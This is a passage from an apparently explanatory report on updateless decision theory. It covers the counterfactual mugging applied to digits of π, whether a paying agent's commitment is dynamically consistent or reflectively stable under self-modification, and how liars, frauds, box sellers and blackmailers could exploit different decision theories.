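One commenter objected that this does not establish an objective fact about what the agent would do if the digit were even, because the answer depends on how the predictor makes the edit. An agent that knew the predictor's method could rewrite itself to get the reward. The commenter accepted that there is an objective fact about what the agent would do if told that the digit was even, which the predictor can find by running the program with that message as input. But an agent that checks the message will notice that it is false, so this works cleanly only for agents that cannot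 or do not check.

The surgery also gives some agents a reason to pay, similar to the simulation argument in the original problem. Another comment on Nesov's post points out that an agent whose calculation returns "even" cannot tell whether the digit is really even or the predictor has edited the agent's program, so it should act as if it did not know the digit. Repeating the calculation every week does not help, because the edited program would return the same answer every time.

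### Early digits and remote ones

Few people would hand over $100 because the second decimal digit of π is 4, and a UDT agent would normally refuse too. Almost anyone who can follow the offer already knows that π begins 3.14, so the probability of the paying branch is above the limit of 100/101. A participant in the discussion of logical probabilities argued that if the fact is simple enough, the agent would have worked it out before it could have promised anything.

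One of Nesov's readers asked whether he would still pay if the predictor replaced the digit of π with the number 0, and how anyone could work out what would happen if 0 were odd. Nesov answered that the cases differ in degree. An agent knows a remote digit from one calculation, which the predictor can edit without disturbing much else. Whether 1 is even affects so much of what the agent knows that the edit would be hard to make, but Nesov thought the idea extended to such facts.

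Several participants in the later discussion considered a predictor with a similar limit. It compares the shortest proof of "if the digit is even, the agent pays" with the shortest proof of "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", and predicts whichever action has the shorter proof. For a remote digit, the shortest proof may follow the agent's program, which gives the predictor the information it needs. For an early digit that is in fact odd, both statements have short proofs because anything follows from a false assumption, so comparing them reveals little about the agent.

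Whether a digit counts as remote depends on how easily the agent can calculate it. The 10,000th digit is remote for a person with a pencil but not for one with a laptop. An agent that gets better at arithmetic over a hundred weeks of demands may come to find that digit as obvious as the second one, so the receiving branch would seem less and less possible. This would matter much less if the predictor used a new, blindly chosen digit each week. About half the digits would be odd, so a payer could expect to receive rewards in the actual world, just as it can with fresh coins.

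### Whether to be updateless about mathematics

The main argument for paying is that a programmer who cannot calculate the digit, but is writing an agent that can, should make the agent pay even after it has proved that the digit is even. At the programmer's odds of ½, an agent that pays gains an expected $4,950 per demand. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) proposes that an agent keep a "logical prior" inherited from makers who could not calculate such facts. Such an agent would refuse to calculate certain facts and would pay in the mugging, but would calculate the same digit if someone offered it a straight bet.

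Giving odd and even a probability of ½ each favours using the calculated digit in an ordinary bet but ignoring it in the mugging. Suppose someone offers the agent an even-money $100 bet on whether the digit is odd or even. Calculating the digit and backing the right answer wins $100 in either case, while guessing has an expected value of zero. In the mugging, an agent that uses its calculation as a reason to refuse saves $100 if the digit is even and forfeits $10,000 if it is odd. The agent can therefore apparently calculate the digit, provided that the answer does not change what it pays.

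Some participants in the discussion of logical probabilities saw no reason to treat mathematical and physical ignorance differently. One described a safe that contains some ordinary fact and opens with a combination that the agent can find only by solving a mathematical problem. Ignorance of the contents and ignorance of the solution then feel exactly alike. Another participant would keep paying even if the fact became as plain as 2 + 2 = 4, so long as the predictor had demonstrably chosen its question at random. (A predictor that picks a digit it already knows is a separate worry.)

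The argument against paying on a digit of π depends on what an agent learns from a calculation. In UDT, an observation tells the agent where it is within a fixed collection of possible worlds. A mathematical discovery can show that some of those worlds were never possible, which changes the value of every policy. The participant who made this argument tentatively concluded that the agent should not pay. Unlike the mere passing of weeks, the argument gives someone who pays on a coin a principled reason to refuse on a digit. But it doesn't solve the problem for the programmer, who knows that one of the two worlds is impossible but has to write the program without knowing which.

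Nesov thought the digit and the coin were essentially the same case. He told a commenter that he had changed his mind more than once about whether a human should pay, and that in the meantime he trusted the theory over his intuitions.

Demski and Garrabrant list logical updatelessness among the open problems of decision theory. UDT relies on an earlier self that can foresee every situation, but an agent with limited computing power keeps thinking of possibilities its earlier self missed. LessWrong's entry mentions one proposed tool, the logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. An updateless agent would still need to choose when to take its prior from such an algorithm. If it does so before the algorithm has worked out the digit, it pays every week, and it also keeps every crude estimate the algorithm had not yet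 corrected. If it waits until the algorithm has worked out the digit, it refuses from the first visit.

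## Whether the commitment to pay holds over time

An agent that has settled on a prior and decided to pay might still depart from its plan in a later week. It might also rewrite the decision procedure that led it to the plan, or keep paying but come to believe that it should never have started. An agent can be safe from one of these failures and vulnerable to another, so whether its commitment is stable depends on which failure is meant.

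### The same plan in week 100

A UDT agent is dynamically consistent, meaning that its later choices agree with the plan it judged best earlier. Suppose f* is the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior, and the agent has followed it since week 0. By week 100 the agent has answered a hundred demands, so the policies still open to it are those that contain those hundred answers, including f*. A UDT agent by definition ranks these policies by the same probabilities and values as before, so f*, which ranked first among all policies, also ranks first among these.

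The sums for the same-coin mugging show this directly. In week 100, the value of the whole policy is

V = (value of weeks 0 to 99) + d¹⁰⁰ × $4,950 × (a₁₀₀ + d · a₁₀₁ + d² · a₁₀₂ + ...).

As before, d is the weekly discount factor, and each a is 1 if the agent pays that week and 0 if it refuses. The part of V from weeks 0 to 99 combines the money the agent has already paid on tails with the rewards it would already have received on heads, and nothing it does now changes either. The rest of V is largest when the agent pays every week. With d at 0.99, refusing only in week 100 would lower V by about $1,812.

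An agent can be consistent even if its payoffs don't add up in this way. Someone whose losses hurt more as their savings shrink might plan to pay thirty times and then refuse, and stopping would be just as consistent. But because the payoffs do add up here, each week is independent of earlier weeks. An agent that misses a payment in week 50 through weakness or forgetfulness does best, judged by its prior, to resume in week 51. If the predictor rewarded only agents that pay every week, it would have no reason to resume.

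Impatience that changes over time often causes people to break plans, but it can't disrupt this series of payments either. Many people would wait an extra day for a larger sum if the wait were a month away, but not if it started today. In the same-coin mugging, however, each loss falls in the same week as its matching reward, so impatience affects both equally.

An updateful agent is inconsistent if it hears about the series before the toss. At that point it gives heads a probability of ½ and, with d at 0.99, values being a payer at $495,000. It also knows that it will refuse once it has seen tails, and that the predictor will foresee this, so it expects nothing if it stays free to choose. It would therefore give up to $495,000 for a device that forced it to pay. After tails, it would give up to $10,000 to get rid of the device. (The device has to make this impossible, because a predictor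 that foresaw the escape would pay nothing on heads.)

An imaginary critic in Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues that an agent that updates has an incentive to become one that does not. But *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* points out that the agent has this incentive only before it learns the crucial fact, and only if it understands the whole situation and has a chance to commit by then. Demski's agent first hears of the offer together with the result. An updateful agent in that position never wants to bind itself, and it refuses in both week 0 and week 100, so its choices during the series do not conflict.

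What an updateful agent chooses after learning the result conflicts with what it would have chosen before. If every demand depends on the same coin flip, this conflict arises once, however many demands follow, but if a new coin is flipped each time, it could arise every week. Someone who pays for a while, then loses heart and stops, changes course partway through the series, as would an agent that updates on each piece of evidence after a delay.

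### Whether the agent would rewrite itself

Dynamic consistency concerns the choices an agent makes with a given decision procedure, while reflective stability concerns whether an agent that could rewrite the procedure would keep it. Researchers call this "tiling" because a stable property repeats from one version of the agent to the next, like tiles across a floor. *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's invitation to work on the problem, describes the problem as analysing when one agent, the predecessor, will choose to modify another, the successor. The successor may be the same agent a week later.

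A UDT agent already does what it would have committed itself to do, so it has no obvious reason to rewrite itself. Demski's 2024 essay called it only a conjecture that the agent would leave itself unchanged, since Demski knew of no theorem that established this. Demski also suspected that an agent with a broad prior, which gives some probability to many strange worlds, would probably rewrite itself out of ignorance. If people can see that such an agent learns badly, the agent could presumably see it too.

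One of the essay's readers thought the conjecture was false for a different reason. Rewriting oneself today and acting next week are separate decisions that may be correlated with different facts. The earlier self would not want the later self to act on correlations that the earlier decision lacks. The reader was extending an argument that Finnveden makes with a small example in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*

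Alice and Bob each choose an agent to play a Prisoner's Dilemma for them, in which each player can pay $1 to send the other $10. Alice can deploy either an updateless version of EDT or a program that always defects by sending nothing. She thinks Bob is equally likely to deploy either. She is almost certain that two updateless agents would make the same choice, but she believes that her choice of agent tells her nothing about what happens on Bob's side. Nobody observes or predicts anybody else.

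Once deployed, the updateless agent would cooperate. Under Alice's prior, cooperating costs it $1 and has a ½ probability of bringing in $10, for an expected gain of $4. Defecting would gain it about $0, because Bob's updateless agent would then almost certainly defect too. Alice's own calculation is different because no agent she deploys makes Bob's agent more likely to cooperate.

| Alice deploys | Bob's agent cooperates | Bob's agent defects | Expected value |
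|---|---|---|---|
| The updateless agent | $9 | −$1 | $4 |
| The defector | $10 | $0 | $5 |

She deploys the defector because it leaves her $1 better off whatever Bob's agent does. An EDT agent would therefore not always turn itself into an updateless version of EDT, and Finnveden suspects this result generalises.

Alice in this example is an ordinary, updateful EDT agent. The reader claimed that an updateless parent would also reject an updateless successor. That seems a small step from Alice's case, because an agent that has not yet observed anything has nothing to update on, so the two kinds of EDT make the same choices.

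The example doesn't carry over directly to the same-coin mugging, because it excludes prediction and the mugger is a predictor. Finnveden notes that if Alice and Bob could each see what the other had deployed, the updateless agent would be a much better choice. But a careless predictor could bring the problem back. Suppose it bases its forecasts on a copy of the agent's program that it made before the toss, and the copy has no chance to rewrite itself. An agent that later rewrites itself to refuse pays nothing on tails and still collects on heads. Under the prior, this is worth $5,000 a week, compared with $4,950 for paying, so a UDT agent would make the change.

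Demski replied to the reader that tiling results always depend on assumptions, so one should ask when an agent would keep its decision procedure. Here the assumption would be that an action has the same correlations as an earlier self-rewrite that enforces it. This assumption follows Yudkowsky's idea that the environment should respond only to the policy an agent carries out, not to the "rituals of cognition" that produce it. The careless predictor breaks this rule by rewarding an agent that would refuse to pay, while Nesov's predictor obeys it by paying for what the agent would actually do.

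The reader agreed that the assumption would be enough but doubted that it often holds. A human deciding whether to program an early AI system to take some action presumably correlates mostly with other humans and other evolved species, while a superintelligence deciding on the same action a thousand years later would correlate mostly with other superintelligences. Demski treated the assumption as part of a sanity check, arguing that a decision theory should behave well in the easy cases where the assumption holds, and that in harder cases it would be enough for the agent to choose its successor sensibly. Demski also thought it quite plausible that UDT would need to be generalised.

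### The tiling theorems of 2025

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) gave mathematical sketches of the missing theorems in *Understanding Trust*. They suppose that every act of rewriting has an outwardly identical counterpart that rewrites nothing, such as a robot pretending to solder its own circuits. A policy's "effective policy" replaces each act of rewriting with this pretence and includes the changed behaviour directly. Their fairness assumption is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility by the agent's prior.

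For the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once, the theorem follows almost immediately. Any policy that involves rewriting has an effective policy that behaves the same and, by fairness, has the same value. So the agent always has an equally good policy without rewriting, and never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. In the same-coin mugging, an agent that rewrites itself to pay every week gains nothing over one that just pays every week. The agent can still be indifferent under the theorem, so it might rewrite itself for no reason, but even a small penalty for rewriting would stop it.

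Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that chooses all its answers in one calculation never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee. This seems to matter less for the mugging than for most problems, since the agent faces the same two options every week and can easily work out the whole policy at the start.

Realistic agents have to reconsider in new situations, so Demski and colleagues also consider Dai's original version of UDT, in which the agent picks one answer at a time. Such an agent can have a good reason to rewrite itself. Suppose the predictor makes 50 demands and offers a single reward for meeting all of them. Under the agent's prior, each payment has an expected cost of $50 and an expected return of $5,000 times the probability that the agent makes the other 49. If it puts that probability below 1%, it refuses every time. Paying all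 50 has an expected net value of $2,500, so the agent would rewrite itself to do that. This can't happen under the terms of Demski's story, because each payment there has its own reward.

One theorem for this version of UDT assumes that no such traps exist, an assumption Demski and colleagues admit they cannot justify. A more careful theorem lets the agent know what rule it will follow without knowing what it will choose, but the agent must value its unknown future choice at least as highly as if it knew the best one. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The theorem also covers only rewrites that change a single answer, so it doesn't cover the change that would matter most in an endless mugging, which is one that alters the agent's answer to every future demand.

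Demski's earlier worry about broad priors also still applies, because the fairness assumption concerns what the agent expects. Suppose the prior assigns a one-in-a-million chance that a being pays $1 billion to any agent that really rewrites itself and nothing to one that pretends. The agent then expects to gain $1,000 from rewriting itself, even into a program that behaves exactly as before. The assumption fails even though no such being exists. A broad prior contains many such possibilities, some rewarding rewriting and some penalising it, and they would have to cancel exactly for the assumption to hold.

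Demski (2025), in *Communication & Trust Writing Notes*, describes an attempt to improve the theorems by letting instances of UDT communicate. *Tiling Without Omniscience* extends the more careful theorem to agents that misjudge the value of their own future choices. In its basic result, such an agent expects to gain no more from rewriting itself than the amount of its error, and the average error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns.

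The proofs in *Tiling Without Omniscience* deserve caution until others have checked them. Even if they are right, an average that shrinks to zero allows occasional mistakes. The paper still restricts the agent to rewriting one answer at a time, so a mistake in the mugging would affect one payment, whereas an agent free to rewrite all its answers could end the series with a single mistake.

### Feeling foolish in week 100

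Suppose the agent has kept its plan and its procedure, but in week 100 it feels foolish. It might want to reject the prior that supported paying.

The agent could stop paying on the ground that its prior about the coin was wrong, but the reports of tails are weak evidence of that. Someone who began by thinking every bias equally likely would put the chance of tails at 2/3 after seeing the coin land tails once. A hundred reports of the same toss would not change that figure. At those odds, paying would still have had an expected value of about $3,267 a week.

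Suppose that in week 60 the agent finds better evidence in the maker's records, which show that the coin lands tails 99.5% of the time, and that it would have found them after heads as well. At those odds, paying loses $49.50 a week on average. Whether a UDT agent should stop depends on how the predictor decides the reward. Demski and colleagues show this with a coin of unknown bias that the predictor tosses several times as a demonstration before the toss that counts. If the predictor bases the reward on what the agent would have done after the same demonstration, the best policy is to estimate the bias and refuse when the outcome that requires payment is too likely. If the predictor averages what the agent would have done over every demonstration it might have seen, the best policy is to pay whatever the demonstration shows.

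If the predictor takes the maker's records into account, an agent that stops paying because of those records is still keeping its commitment. The best policy always included stopping if such records turned up.

Most people who feel foolish in week 100 would have no evidence of this kind. They would accept that the coin was fair but no longer care. Demski's imaginary critic holds that an agent cannot take this attitude to its own prior, because the prior is the most accurate description of reality it can give. He cites Ben Levinstein's result that agents tend to expect their own beliefs to be more useful in later decisions than the alternatives. For instance, an agent whose prior gives tails a probability of ½ would expect to lose $4,950 a week by acting as if tails were certain.

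Demski answers that this holds only for rival beliefs that the agent can write down in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs, or her own future beliefs, are more accurate than her current ones without knowing what those beliefs are. This is a good reply for an agent that expects to learn things it can't yet describe, but it is little help to the agent in week 100, whose later belief is just that the coin landed tails. A UDT agent could have described that belief from the start, and its best policy was still to pay.

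Feeling foolish gives a UDT agent no reason, by its own standards, to disown the prior. Someone who gives up UDT can still refuse to pay in week 100 without contradicting their current beliefs and desires, since they are certain of tails and want the money. Their refusal contradicts only their earlier plan, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether that is irrational.

### Resolve and loyalty to a past self

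Philosophers disagree about how an agent should treat plans it expects to want to abandon. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will want later and considers only the plans it would then carry out. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and sticks to it, even when it would otherwise prefer to stop. Edward McClennen, who defended resolute choice, argued that resolute agents do better by their own standards, partly because they don't need to use resources to bind themselves. Before the toss, a sophisticated updateful agent rules out the plan to pay every week because it knows it would refuse on tails, so it looks for a way to bind itself. A resolute agent adopts the plan before the toss and pays when the time comes.

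Resolute choice thus leads to the same payments as UDT if the agent learns of the series before it learns the result. Demski's agent, however, had no plan to be resolute about at the first visit. By the time it could make one, it knew the coin had landed tails, and a plan to pay no longer looked best by its updated probabilities. A UDT agent needs no earlier plan, because when asked to pay, it works out what the best plan would have been.

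Critics of resolute choice object that in week 100 the agent can choose only what to do from then on. If it sees no other reason to pay, its past decision to pay may not give it one. Michael Bratman, who gives plans a large role in rational life, suggested asking whether the agent would be glad at the end to have stuck to its plan and would regret having given in. Someone who keeps to a diet usually would, but an agent that keeps paying on tails probably wouldn't, because it gets poorer every week. In an endless series, it also never reaches an end from which to look back.

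The compromise mentioned earlier, which treats paying as loyalty to one's past self, can answer the complaint that nobody had promised this predictor anything. On this account, a person makes one general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, which covers even offers they have never heard of. If they made it before learning how the coin landed, it plausibly covers every demand in the series. There is still the problem of how far anyone can commit to what they haven't foreseen.

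Loyalty to a promise may explain better than calculation why someone would reluctantly keep paying, but it is also easier to give up. The person who receives a promise can usually release the one who made it, so someone who makes a promise to themselves seems free to cancel it whenever they like. UDT involves no promise that the agent could cancel.

Some philosophers would say that paying is the best policy and refusing is the best act, so UDT and its rivals answer different questions. *Coherent Care*, an essay sympathetic to UDT, rejects this. It argues that an agent is a collection of decisions that work together toward a shared purpose, as an animal's organs and habits do, and that good advice should not set those decisions against each other. The comparison seems weaker for the mugging than for most choices, because the agent that pays on tails never exists in the same world as the one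 that would have collected on heads, while an animal's organs all exist together.

The same essay describes UDT's need for a prior as a disadvantage, because a CDT or EDT agent can choose from its current beliefs alone. In week 100, a UDT agent has to remember or reconstruct odds that it stopped believing long ago.

*Coherent Care* also sketches how an agent might refuse to pay without being in conflict with itself. Suppose the agent wants money in the real world, whichever world is real. The coin toss then helps determine what the agent values, and the agent may decline to sacrifice its interests in one outcome to its interests in the other. The essay presents this idea as unfinished. If it works, it would defend only an agent that was also willing to turn the arrangement down before the toss, not one that would have accepted then and wants to leave only because the coin landed tails.

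## Whether an agent that keeps paying is exploited

Someone who watched the agent hand over its hundredth $100 would probably say that the predictor was exploiting it. That could mean at least four things, by this report's own division, and the honest same-coin mugging fits only one of them. An agent suffers a sure loss if its choices leave it poorer in every possible outcome, although other choices would have cost it nothing. It suffers an expected loss if its choices lose money on average by its own prior. It suffers an actual loss if it loses money in the branch that turned out to be real, whatever it would have gained in other branches. It faces an invited demand if somebody makes the demand only because the agent would comply.

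### Testing the honest predictor

Philosophers often illustrate sure loss with a money pump. In Gustafsson's (2022) version, someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, this person swaps it for C, swaps C for B, and then pays a small sum to swap B for A. They end up with A again and less money. The agent that keeps paying the predictor does not face a sure loss, because on heads the same policy would have brought it $10,000 a week. It has no expected loss either, since each week of paying is worth $4,950 by its prior. At those odds the predictor loses $4,950 a week on average, so it does not seem to be exploiting the agent.

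The agent's willingness to pay does not cause the demands. The predictor in Demski's story says it will come every week because the coin landed tails, so it would also return to an agent that refused. Even if the predictor skipped agents that would refuse, paying would still be worth $4,950 a week by the agent's prior, and refusing would still be worth nothing. Attracting demands by being willing to pay is a reason for complaint only if the policy of paying also leaves the agent worse off by its prior.

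After 100 weeks, the agent has actually lost $10,000. A householder who insures against fire for thirty years and never has one also loses money, and few people would say an honest insurer had exploited them. But the householder pays each premium while a fire is still possible, whereas the agent pays after learning that no reward can come.

How much this matters depends on whether the agent should update, which is the original dispute. A critic who judges the agent only by what it now knows will call the payments a sure loss. But that criticism does not show that the agent fails by its own standard, as the owner of A, B and C does.

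An agent that still acts on even odds after a report of tails would not accept every bet on heads. Suppose that after the report, a bookmaker offers the agent a $40 ticket that pays $100 if the coin landed heads. Buying the ticket only after a report of tails costs $40 on tails and earns nothing on heads. This policy is worth −$20 by the prior, so the agent declines. An honest party can get money from the agent on tails only if what that party does on heads depends on the agent's answer.

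An updateful agent is easier to exploit in one respect. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, points out that outsiders may be able to profit from someone whose preferences change predictably, for instance by selling them something and later buying it back for less. The preferences of an updateful agent that hears about the mugging before the toss change in this way. Suppose a dealer sells it a device for $1,000 that forces it to pay the predictor, and secretly keeps a spare key. The agent then loses money however the coin lands. After tails, it buys the key for another $1,000 to escape the weekly payments. After heads, it has paid for the device but gets no reward, because the predictor foresaw that it would have bought the key after tails.

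This example, also worked out here, depends on the dealer keeping the key secret, since an agent that knew about it would not have bought the device. A UDT agent has no use for the device or the key.

### A buyer who expects to lose

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives a clearer case of exploitation. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Buyer and seller both believe her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box the buyer takes has only a 25% chance of containing $3, so buying has an expected value of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

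A buyer who follows CDT buys anyway. He reasons that his choice cannot affect what the seller did yesterday. If she predicted that he would take one box, the other is full, and if she predicted that he would take neither, both are full. At least one box is always full, so the probabilities he gives to each box being full must add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least ½. He therefore expects to gain at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box. Once he has paid, he realises that the box is probably empty and regrets the purchase.

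Repetition makes the buyer worse off. If the seller makes a new prediction each time and her errors are independent, 100 purchases cost him an expected $25, and he has only about a 3% chance of coming out ahead. Experience does not help him, because the argument for buying works whatever probabilities he assigns to her predictions. In the same-coin mugging, by contrast, the payer's expected gain grows every week.

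Oesterheld and Conitzer turn the expected loss into a sure one by adding an earlier step. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer cannot commit on Monday to buying nothing on Tuesday. He knows he will buy a box and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays the $0.20. He has then lost $0.20 for certain, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

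Defenders of CDT could deny that anyone can predict them well enough, but the seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box she expects the buyer to leave. He then expects a profit of at least 5 cents from one of the boxes, while she expects to make 5.5 cents from him. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends CDT but also argues that a predictor could use ordinary statistical patterns well enough to set up Newcomb's problem with present technology.

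The buyer might toss a coin to choose a box, which would give him an expected profit of $0.50 if the seller filled one box as usual. She can prevent this by emptying both boxes whenever she sees him toss a coin. A CDT buyer then has a causal reason not to randomise and faces the original problem again.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, objects that a sensible version of CDT would not buy a box. On his version, an option must still look best at the moment of choice, given what choosing it reveals about the prediction. Neither box passes this test, nor does buying nothing, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer can expect a profit and has no reason to pay on Monday. If she can, no choice is stable, although Schwarz thinks buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box. He also sees little wrong with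 paying $0.20 to stop oneself from doing something stupid the next day.

This reply seems to protect a careful causal theorist from the charge that CDT requires the purchase. It does less to explain what that theorist should do when the seller can foresee everything. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow presents a related case in which a causal agent pays $60 to swap whichever box it has just taken for another. He admits that exploitable behaviour and long-run poverty appear damning, but he urges caution about concluding that they are.

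Another possible repair is for the buyer to follow on Tuesday the policy CDT would have favoured on Monday. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this prevents the sure loss, because refusing to pay on Monday and then buying nothing costs less than paying $0.20. But if Tuesday's sale is the only decision, he still buys a box, because he treats the prediction as independent of his policy. A UDT agent treats the prediction as dependent on its policy, so under its prior it expects any policy of buying to lose $0.25, and it declines.

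### Liars and persistent frauds

The box seller can't exploit an agent that pays under UDT, but others can. The calculation in favour of paying assumes that the predictor would have paid on heads, and when the coin lands tails, the agent never sees whether it would have. The calculations below for liars, frauds and selective predictors are this report's own.

Suppose first that the coin really landed tails and the only doubt is about the reward. Let r be the prior probability that the predictor would have paid a willing agent on heads. Paying once is then worth

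½ × r × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $5,000r − $50,

which is positive when r is above 1%. At r = 2%, each payment is worth $50 by the prior, so a UDT agent pays every week, even though it thinks the predictor is almost certainly lying. If it is a liar, and the coin landed tails, the agent loses $100 a week and never finds out. It has accepted a long shot at a good price, but the liar is still cheating it.

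A fraud might also lie about the coin, either by reporting tails however it landed or by never tossing it. The agent then loses $100 to a fraud in every outcome instead of in half of them. Paying a single demand has an expected value of $4,950r − $100 × (1 − r), where r is now the probability that the predictor is real. This is positive only if r is above about 1.98%.

The number of visits can give such a fraud away. Suppose the agent's prior gives a probability of 0.1 to a real predictor and 0.9 to a fraud. Both make a first visit. After each visit, the real predictor returns a week later with probability ½ and otherwise never comes back, whichever way the coin landed. It offers a separate reward for each payment. The fraud always claims tails and always returns. By the prior, a policy of paying the nth demand adds

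0.1 × (½)ⁿ⁻¹ × $4,950 − 0.9 × $100

to the agent's total, leaving out discounting.

| Demand | Expected gain from a real predictor | Expected loss to a fraud | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $495.00 | $90.00 | $405.00 |
| Second | $247.50 | $90.00 | $157.50 |
| Third | $123.75 | $90.00 | $33.75 |
| Fourth | $61.88 | $90.00 | −$28.12 |

The agent pays three demands and refuses the fourth and all later ones. Its policy is worth $596.25 by the prior. A policy of always paying would be worth about −$8,020 at a weekly discount factor of 0.99. (Discounting does not change which demands the agent pays, because it shrinks that week's gain and loss equally.)

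The agent never updates on the coin in this calculation. The $4,950 in every row is still half of $10,000 minus half of $100. The gain shrinks only because a real predictor is increasingly unlikely to have made so many visits, and it would have been just as unlikely to make them after heads. The agent could therefore work out the whole policy before the first visit.

Conditioning on the number of visits alone gives the same answer. The probability that the predictor is real falls from 10% at the first visit to about 2.7% at the third and 1.4% at the fourth, where it is below the threshold of 1.98%. As in Dai's urn, this conditioning is safe because what the agent does at the fourth visit matters only in histories that include a fourth visit. An outsider who saw the agent pay three times on one coin and then stop might suppose that it had finally accepted that the coin landed tails.

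A fraud that copies a real predictor's habits gives the agent no evidence that it is a fraud. If both always return to demand payment, as the real predictor does in Demski's story, paying each demand has an expected value of $405 under the agent's prior, so the agent pays forever. At a discount factor of 0.99, the payments to the fraud have a present value of $10,000.

Using one coin makes this much easier for the fraud, because it only has to repeat its original lie, and an honest predictor would say the same thing if the coin had landed tails. Suppose instead that both the real predictor and the fraud always return and claim to toss a fresh coin every week. The fraud must then keep reporting tails, while an honest predictor has only a (½)ⁿ⁻¹ chance of having reported tails in all the weeks before the nth demand. The calculation is the same as in the table, so the agent again refuses the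 fourth demand in an unbroken run of tails.

An agent with a reputation for paying may also attract frauds, and a UDT agent counts these invited demands as a cost of its policy. Each demand from a real predictor is worth $4,950 and each one from a fraud costs $100, so the agent can tolerate up to 49 fraudulent demands for every real one. If a policy of paying would attract 50 or more for every real one, and the agent cannot tell real demands from fraudulent ones, it refuses them all.

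It is less clear whether being cheated counts against the theory. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) judges agents only in situations that the agents' models describe accurately. It remarks that telling an agent it is playing checkers when it is playing chess would reveal little about its skill at making decisions. On this view, if an agent gave too little prior probability to frauds, the fault is in its prior and not in how it chooses. That seems fair for a single mistaken payment, but less comforting if the same mistake costs the agent money every week.

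### Coins that have already gone against the agent

A predictor could cheat the agent without misreporting any result, by choosing which results to mention. Suppose it looks through many coins, or many digits of π, and approaches the agent only about those that count against the agent. It correctly says that a coin landed tails, but falsely claims that it would have paid the agent on heads. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have ignored it and looked for another.

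If the agent's prior accounts for the predictor selecting coins that will land tails, paying is never rewarded. An agent that pays would lose $100 whenever the predictor finds such a coin, so a UDT agent refuses the first demand and the predictor gets nothing. For the agent, this predictor is equivalent to a fraud that always reports tails, except that its reports are true. If the agent cannot distinguish it from a predictor that picks coins blindly, paying is worthwhile only if the prior probability of facing the blind predictor is above about 1.98%.

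An agent that pays can still profit when the predictor hides some of the heads to avoid paying out. If the predictor hides a share k of the heads and mentions every tails, paying is worth an average of $5,000 × (1 − k) − $50 per coin, which stays positive until the predictor hides 99% of the heads. If it hides nine heads out of ten, the agent still gains $450 per coin on average.

In the same-coin mugging, Demski's predictor would have returned each week with $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, so its visits do not depend on the result. The demands after the first can look like selection because both parties already know that the coin landed tails. If a predictor returned only after tails, it would offer nothing on heads for the later payments, and a UDT agent would refuse to make them, as it does when the only reward is tied to the first payment.

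### Why the agent pays the mugger and refuses a blackmailer

One might expect a UDT agent that hands over money on request to give in to threats as well. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a case called Counterfactual Blackmail, in which an artificial agent has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher, known for her honesty and able to predict the agent perfectly from its source code, has written a virus that would crash the market and cost her and the agent at least $150 million each. Once she releases it, only a payment of $100 million within a day can stop it. She is very cautious and will release it only if she is confident that the agent will pay.

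A CDT agent that finds the virus already released pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. A UDT agent compares policies instead. It refuses to pay, because with a policy of paying it would receive the threat and lose $100 million, whereas if its policy is to refuse, the researcher never releases the virus and it loses nothing.

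The table compares this threat with the mugging and with a blackmailer who threatens everyone, regardless of what they would do. The last case is original to this report.

| Case | Complying, by the prior | Refusing, by the prior | Complying, once the demand has come | Refusing, once the demand has come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual mugging | $4,950 | $0 | −$100 | $0 |
| Blackmailer who threatens only payers | −$100 million | $0 | −$100 million | −$150 million |
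| Blackmailer who threatens everyone | −$100 million | −$150 million | −$100 million | −$150 million |

A UDT agent decides by the first two columns of figures, so it pays the mugger, refuses the blackmailer who targets payers, and pays the one who threatens everyone. An updateful CDT agent decides by the last two columns, so it refuses the mugger and pays both blackmailers. The UDT agent has no general tendency to pay or to refuse. It pays the mugger because a policy of paying brings a reward on heads, and it refuses the selective blackmailer because a policy of paying would bring only the threat.

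Refusing can also bring an actual loss. Suppose the researcher threatens every payer but mistakes one refuser in ten for a payer. Refusing then costs an expected $15 million, compared with $100 million for paying, so a UDT agent still refuses. But sometimes the virus will destroy $150 million that the agent could have saved by paying $100 million. With these sums, refusing is the better policy as long as the blackmailer threatens refusers less than two thirds as often as payers.

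The agent's refusal therefore deters only blackmailers who respond to it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* describes the belief that one's own choice is guaranteed to determine the other agent's response as an especially important misconception. A blackmailer who could convincingly ignore the agent's policy would get the $100 million. But if blackmailers would make themselves stubborn only because the agent pays stubborn ones, paying invites their threats too, and the agent may do better to refuse them as well.

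Choosing a whole policy does not always defeat blackmail. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail, the researcher bases her prediction on an old copy of the agent's program. The agent can still rewrite itself after she takes the copy and before she decides whether to release the virus. A CDT agent sees no benefit in becoming a refuser because it regards the copy's behaviour as independent of its own. On one way of modelling the case, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the change. An updateless version of CDT still pays the blackmailer. A UDT agent refuses because it treats the copy's answer and its own as the result of the same calculation, and it declines the boxes for the same reason.

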